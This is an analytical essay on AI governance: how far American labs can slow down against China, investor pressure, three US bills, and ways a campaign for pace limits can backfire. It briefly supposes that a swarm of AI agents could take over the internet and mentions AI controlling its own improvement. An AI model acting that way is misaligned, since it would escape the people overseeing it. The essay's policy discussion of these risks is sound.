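China is the hardest case. Amodei wants companies in democracies to slow down without giving up the American lead, and it isn't obvious that they can do both. Suppose American companies are 8 months ahead, and we measure progress in months of their work at full speed. The table shows where they would stand after two years.

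| American pace | Rival's pace | How far the slowdown delays American AI | American lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 6 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 100% | 12 months | None, the rival is 4 months ahead |
| 50% | 75% | 12 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 50% | 12 months | 8 months |

A developer whose rival is moving at full speed loses a month of its lead for every month it delays. An 8-month lead therefore allows a delay of at most 8 months, which is less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to use for safety research. A longer delay requires the rival to slow down too, either because it has agreed to or because it can't get enough chips.

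In the November essay, Amodei favours both coordination with China on AI safety and "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling it advanced chips. The two policies conflict, because relaxing the restrictions is the most valuable concession the United States could offer in a negotiation. The example may exaggerate the problem a little, since a rival that learns from American models will slow down somewhat when progress on those models slows.

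The US and Chinese governments have made a small start. Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials who used it to discuss real accidents would learn more about what each side fears and what it might let the other inspect, though the hotline itself wouldn't limit AI.

### Investors who want growth

The September announcements came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company was boasting of a market worth $30 trillion. According to Basu, a leaked version of its prospectus described a route to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Most people who bought the shares in November were presumably paying for the growth, even though they had been told about the danger.

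Anthropic's shareholders can't easily punish its leaders for slowing down. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a trust elects most of the board, and that a company held by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. Amodei and the other founders therefore have much more power of their own than most company heads, so shareholder pressure is a weaker excuse for them. But they still need money, and shareholders who can't outvote them can sell, which makes it more expensive to raise funds for chips and to pay staff in shares.

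On the day of the accord, Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A private company avoids the pressure of a daily share price, but investors who buy in at that valuation also expect rapid growth.

A law that covers every company would remove the fear of losing customers and staff to a faster rival, which is probably the biggest drawback of stopping alone. It would also let chief executives justify stopping to their investors, who could not sack them for obeying the law. But it would not protect a share price that depends on models far more capable than today's, so investors with most of their money in one AI company would still have a financial reason to oppose it.

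### The bills before Congress

In the November essay, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation and listed five elements of a good law. The law would require companies to assess the risks of their models, accept tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the companies. It would also limit speed, to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development as a whole. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

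By then, members of Congress had written their own proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Little, unless the regulator blocks a model |
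| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Could delay releases, with less effect on models used internally |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, and makes developers liable for harm their models unintentionally do to others | Lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the four company heads said they wanted. Its evaluators would answer to the government, which would fix the main weakness of the voluntary evaluators. Its limits would apply to every company under American law. The government would set the pace, so the companies would not need to agree on one.

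The draft's timetable is a problem, however, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028, well after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would also bring as much progress as three years did at the earlier rate. A shorter law that brought in the evaluators first might do more good than a complete one that took effect late.

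The politics are difficult too. The draft has only one Republican backer. The vice president has spoken in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to overturn a presidential veto. None of the three proposals would override stricter state laws, so they would not give OpenAI the consistent national requirements that Altman asked for in September. An American law also can't bind a Chinese company, although it could make American companies keener on a treaty that would, just as the threat of domestic rules made DuPont keener on a treaty.

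### Was the September agreement progress?

The best argument that the agreement mattered starts with how unlikely it looked in the spring. Many people had assumed that no company head would propose a slowdown because the others would take advantage. Amodei proposed one while his company was, by Karpf's account, winning the race, and three rivals agreed within a day. Each now knows that the others have agreed publicly, so none can easily claim that it would slow down if only its competitors were willing to talk. The statements exposed all four companies to an expensive lawsuit, a greater risk than most signatories of open letters take. They also led to further steps. Anthropic let evaluators in, five other companies promised outside audits, and a draft law now includes a power to limit the pace of development. Similarly, DuPont endorsed a general limit on CFCs a year before any treaty required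 cuts.

It is just as easy to argue that the four gave up nothing by agreeing on 12 September. They endorsed a slowdown without saying how much slower, from when or by what measure, so no later conduct could clearly break the promise. Seventeen days later they met with the president and most of the industry, and the resulting document covered audits but not the pace of development. New models kept arriving, and each company could blame the delay in slowing down on antitrust law, China or the government.

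On the evidence up to early December, the sceptics are right about pace, and the optimists have a fair case on verification. A binding limit would need outside evaluators inside a frontier company, which was hard to imagine a year earlier. But their presence does not prevent the company from speeding up.

The SAFE AI Act is a better test than another round of statements. All four company heads could say publicly whether they support its power to limit capability growth and, if not, what wording they would accept. Exxon's record is a reason to also ask congressional staff what the companies' lobbyists have been saying about the Act.

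## Recognising when the strategy backfires

Persuading influential people can leave the world in more danger. A frightened billionaire may start an AI company instead of backing a limit. A law meant to restrain the largest companies may protect them from smaller rivals. Opponents may respond to a campaign's first successes by outspending it, and the campaign may discredit itself by exaggerating. A limit that a few rich people arranged may collapse because the public never wanted it. Campaigners can look for early signs of each problem.

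### Frightened people who start AI companies

Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb led to more research on it, and warnings about AI have had a similar effect. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman, Musk and several colleagues launched OpenAI that December. The email became public because Musk later sued the company.

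Altman was also working on a letter about regulation. In June 2015 he proposed holding it back until the new laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed. Altman was already worried about AI and said he would support regulation, but he put building the technology first.

Musk testified in April 2026 that he had asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*. The judge pointed out that Musk had since started another AI company despite these fears.

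People who warned about AI had helped Google's side of this rivalry too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to take superintelligence seriously, helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Altman later called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. However, Yudkowsky had at first wanted to speed AI up, so not all of this influence came from warnings (Hagey, 2025, *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*).

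Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Dario Amodei explained the decision by asking why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, describes the company's decision to build a technology it considers so dangerous as a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Altman reasoned the same way about Google in 2015.

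A person who responds to a warning about AI by starting an AI company has to believe that AI is dangerous, that somebody will build it whatever happens, that the current leader can't be trusted, and that they themselves would do better. Most people who give such warnings argue only for the first belief and leave the listener to assume the rest.

These companies might not have appeared otherwise. Altman has said that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks, and that it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" (Fortune, 2025). That suggests it took unusual motives to start such a company. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, concluded that other companies and investors didn't put huge sums into scaling up language models until ChatGPT appeared.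 Google's executives had turned down their own head of AI research when he asked for a bigger effort.

On the other hand, Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, so somebody would probably have scaled it up eventually. Musk might also have found another reason to compete with Google if Page had been more tactful. The founders' accounts are weak evidence, because people fighting in court over who betrayed an ideal have good reason to say they started with one. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle the matter either. Most likely, fear brought the race forward by a few years, but nobody can measure this.

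Anthropic's case is more mixed. OpenAI would have carried on without Anthropic's founders, so their departure added a strong competitor. But Amodei also proposed the September slowdown and let outside evaluators in. A person who builds AI out of fear may support a limit later, though there is then one more company to restrain.

A campaign can do this kind of damage even when its conversion rate looks good. Suppose it briefs 50 wealthy people and 10 of them back a limit, each raising the chance that it is adopted by 0.1 percentage points, for a total of 1 point. If one of the other 40 funds a new frontier company that lowers the chance by 2 points, the campaign has done more harm than good, despite converting 20% of the people it briefed.

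The early sign is a listener who asks which company is most careful, or whether they can still invest. The briefer should reply that another careful company still adds to the race, then return to the request. It is also reasonable to ask any investor who speaks out, as Paul Tudor Jones did, which AI shares they own.

### Rules that protect the largest companies

Regulation can help the companies it restrains if it hurts their smaller competitors more. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on tests and audits. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, so the law would cost it about 0.03% of its revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $40 million would have to spend half of that revenue to comply.

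Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge in August 2026 and again around the start of December, after Amodei proposed that companies pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. On the day of Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's leaders said that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

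People who want stricter regulation are suspicious too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". There is also evidence that at least one leading company has considered how to keep competitors out. In an October 2022 email, which the blogger Willison reproduced from the court case, Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a small free model would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". That plan had nothing to do with safety rules, but it makes the suspicion easier to understand.

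Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed compulsory testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model only over those four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

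These exemptions answer most of the complaint about start-ups. Under a rule like this, the company with $40 million in revenue would pay nothing. The exemptions are less help to a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because it would cross the threshold just as it became a serious rival. A limit on pace also tends to preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when it begins. Campaigners should admit this, and could offer something in return, such as stricter duties for the leader or a fixed date for reviewing the limit.

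Some critics would object to any effective rule. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes opponents who call a bill an attack on freely downloadable models even when it leaves those models unrestricted and imposes expensive requirements on the largest closed laboratories. Others accuse people outside the industry of regulatory capture. When Dean Ball, who worked in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, asked Congress to require independent audits, Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* called their proposal regulatory capture disguised as bipartisan wisdom. Ball was working at OpenAI by July 2026, according to Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, which makes the accusation harder to dismiss.

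Companies can also capture a government by persuading it to do nothing. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how AI companies influence regulation and found that the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that regulators should hold back in the national interest. Sacks's objections in August, that a regulator would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, closely resemble these. So an accusation of capture isn't enough to judge whether a rule is good, and someone has to read the rule and work out who would gain from it.

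It is a bad sign when the biggest companies support a clause that small companies and independent experts oppose. Another is an exemption for "safety research" that would let the leading companies keep developing stronger models while everyone else stopped. The best protection is to have people outside the industry write the rules. As ControlAI's Connor Leahy put it in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), "you have to separate the referee from the team players".

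### Opponents who outspend the campaign

A campaign attracts organised opposition only once the limit it proposes looks possible, because the companies and investors who would lose from the limit then have a reason to spend money and lobby against it. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026 and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

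The industry could easily afford much more than $140 million, which is less than one day of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. The other side has money too. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic intended to give "substantial financial backing" to its proposals on testing and job losses. Such backing helps pay for a campaign, but it also gives people like Sacks another reason to say the largest companies are buying the rules they want.

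A fund's election record is a poor guide to what its money achieved, because it can back candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose a fund supports 40 candidates in safe seats, who all win, and 10 in close races, of whom 5 win. It can advertise a 90% success rate even if its money changed no results. After the 2026 midterm elections, the close races and the behaviour of legislators who were never targets will be better evidence of a fund's influence. If those legislators drop strict clauses from their bills because they fear being targeted next, the fund has succeeded even if it won no races.

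In Britain, companies influence ministers more through meetings than through elections. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI in official records from October 2024 to December 2025. The technology department held 314 of them, about five a week. In that department's meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Google and Google DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 appearances by everyone from outside the industry. ControlAI had no meetings there, though it briefed the prime minister's office.

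The evaluators, who collaborate with ControlAI, point out that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. The meetings presumably also covered investment and public services, not just resisting regulation. But the count leaves out informal contacts and meetings with ministers' special advisers, so the true imbalance could be larger.

Campaigners can't win a spending contest, but this imbalance would be fairly easy to reduce. Another 28 appearances by independent scientists, unions or charities, just two a month, would have halved the ratio to about 4.4 to 1. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament could ask ministers to hold these meetings. Money also can't easily replace constituents, whose messages changed votes in the New Hampshire and Michigan experiments.

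An early sign of counter-mobilisation is a friendly legislator who starts repeating the same objection as several colleagues, or who suddenly wants to weaken a clause they used to like. The campaigner should ask who that legislator has been talking to, and should also check whether any company head who has called for a slowdown is financing a fund that opposes one. Exxon, for example, supported a carbon tax while its lobbyists worked against other climate measures.

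### Losing people's trust

Influential people often hear from lobbyists and are used to discounting what they're told, so a campaign that depends on being believed has little room for error. Many people already suspect that AI companies' warnings are advertising. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, he felt he had to say it wasn't a "marketing stunt" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei has blamed the public's dislike of AI on "a crisis of trust", and accepts that companies haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

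Overconfident predictions make this worse. If AI carried a 10% risk of catastrophe each year, there would still be a 59% chance of getting through five years without one (0.9⁵). After five such years, a campaigner who had warned of a 10% annual risk would have nothing to take back, but one who had said disaster was certain within that time would look like a crank, even though the danger had been real.

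Violent language can do the same damage much faster. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted in PauseAI's public online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, but it would still have given politicians who were nervous about campaigners another reason to cancel meetings with them.

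Trust also suffers when a campaign has one plan for the public and another for insiders. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) describe such a plan unusually frankly in *Automation and its Discontents*. They want a lasting ban on advanced AI research and think that anger about sudden job losses could win one. Gradual losses might not provoke enough anger, so they suggest that supporters of a ban might support faster automation in the short run. Some people would have to speed up the job losses while others organised the workers who had lost their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that this is ethically dubious and would undermine itself if it became known. The plan would almost certainly become known in a movement with many members and hostile journalists watching. A good rule is to drop any plan that the campaign couldn't publish.

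Advocates' money and power can also make outsiders distrust their motives. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed communication about AI risk as propaganda paid for by "unaccountable dark money". In a survey of AI safety experts that Transformer describes, the researcher Richard Ngo said outsiders find it hard to trust the field's stated motives, because acting on them often looks like seeking power. Another researcher, Daniel Filan, compared the situation to finding out that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

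An opponent could easily portray Jaan Tallinn's backing of both ControlAI and Anthropic as a conspiracy. Campaigns should publish the names of their large donors and any AI shares those donors hold, and briefers should mention these ties before anyone asks. A campaign already has a problem if its staff hope that a listener won't look something up.

### Limits without public support

Even a completely honest campaign may be asking the wrong people. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei or the rest of the industry decide how fast AI should advance. A pace agreed by a few company heads would affect everyone, and most people would have had no say in it. Most people have no say in the current race either, so the objection is a reason to involve the public rather than to leave things as they are.

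According to Transformer's article, people worried about AI relied for years on private meetings with researchers, executives and officials, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race, but the race started anyway. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First thinks the cause can't match the industry's money and influence unless it joins forces with people who have power of their own, such as workers and voters. He argues that the people AI is already hurting will fight the hardest.

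Protests against superintelligence haven't yet drawn many of these people. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, spoke at a march on Anthropic's office in March 2026. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended, nearly all of them white and most of them men.

The commentator Anton Leicht rejects the idea of a popular movement. He thinks the cause's best assets are its credibility with experts and the vague support most people already have for regulating AI, and that a badly run movement could destroy both. A movement that takes up everybody's complaints might also drop the issue of extinction to win on data centres or child safety.

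Polls offer some support to both sides. In an NBC News poll, American voters felt worse about AI on balance than about ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But a 2025 poll by Seismic found that existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. So most of the anger isn't about the danger that would justify limits on AI development. McCoy replies that people who put their jobs first can still believe in the larger danger. That's true, but a politician who hears only about jobs will probably propose a law to protect them rather than one that addresses the larger danger.

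British campaigns show the importance of turning public support into specific requests. Greenpeace's Climate Vote campaign knocked on 50,000 doors to collect pledges from voters, but sent only about 10,000 emails to parliamentary candidates. The Big Ask, which won a climate law, combined letters from constituents with lobbying of Parliament by staff.

ControlAI has a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, or at least 1,000 for each signature the emails produced. Private briefings have been far more efficient at collecting signatures. But when there is a bill to vote on, letters from constituents give an MP who has signed a reason not to simply vote with the party.

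Support among politicians can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the cause. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak, about 37% of the party's total, but only 49 after the 2024 election. It shrank because members lost their seats, and its share of the party's remaining 121 MPs was slightly higher, at 40%. This is a good reason to recruit from several parties and to have supporters outside Parliament who can persuade the next set of MPs.

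International limits need public support in more than one country. Sterri and Skjelbred think labour movements might coordinate across borders better than a small elite of safety organisations. Unions could openly oppose job losses and ask for limits on frontier AI at the same time, so the idea doesn't depend on secretly speeding up automation. The main objection, which they acknowledge, is that AI may become dangerous before it has put enough people out of work to create such a movement. A union might also accept compensation and retraining instead of pressing for limits on AI development.

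For these reasons, neither approach is likely to be enough without the other. Influential people can get a specific limit onto a government's agenda quickly, and a broad movement can make it politically risky to abandon. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the field's best-known insiders, long treated public persuasion as a distraction but have moved towards combining the two approaches. They met Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the same protest as Elmore.

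A campaign that works with a movement should keep its main demand short enough that any member can check a bill against it. Otherwise, more experienced politicians may use the movement's support to pass something quite different. If a campaign keeps adding famous supporters but few people outside the field could say what limit it wants, it has neglected the public.

### Quarterly checks

| What to check | Warning sign | What to do |
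|---|---|---|
| New investments and jobs of people the campaign has briefed | Anyone has funded, founded or joined a frontier AI company | Ask them why, and change the briefing to answer that reasoning |
| Who supports and opposes each clause of a proposed limit | Only the largest companies like a clause | Have independent lawyers rewrite it |
| Ministers' published meetings and political funds' financial reports | Industry's share of meetings is rising, or a fund has chosen a sponsor as a target | Request meetings for independent experts, and organise constituents in the sponsor's district |
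| Recent briefings, leaflets and interviews, read side by side | A claim that staff would not repeat to a different audience | Correct it publicly and tell the people who heard it |
| Polls on the specific limit, and active supporters in each district | Elite support is growing but public support is not | Move staff and money from private briefings to local organising |
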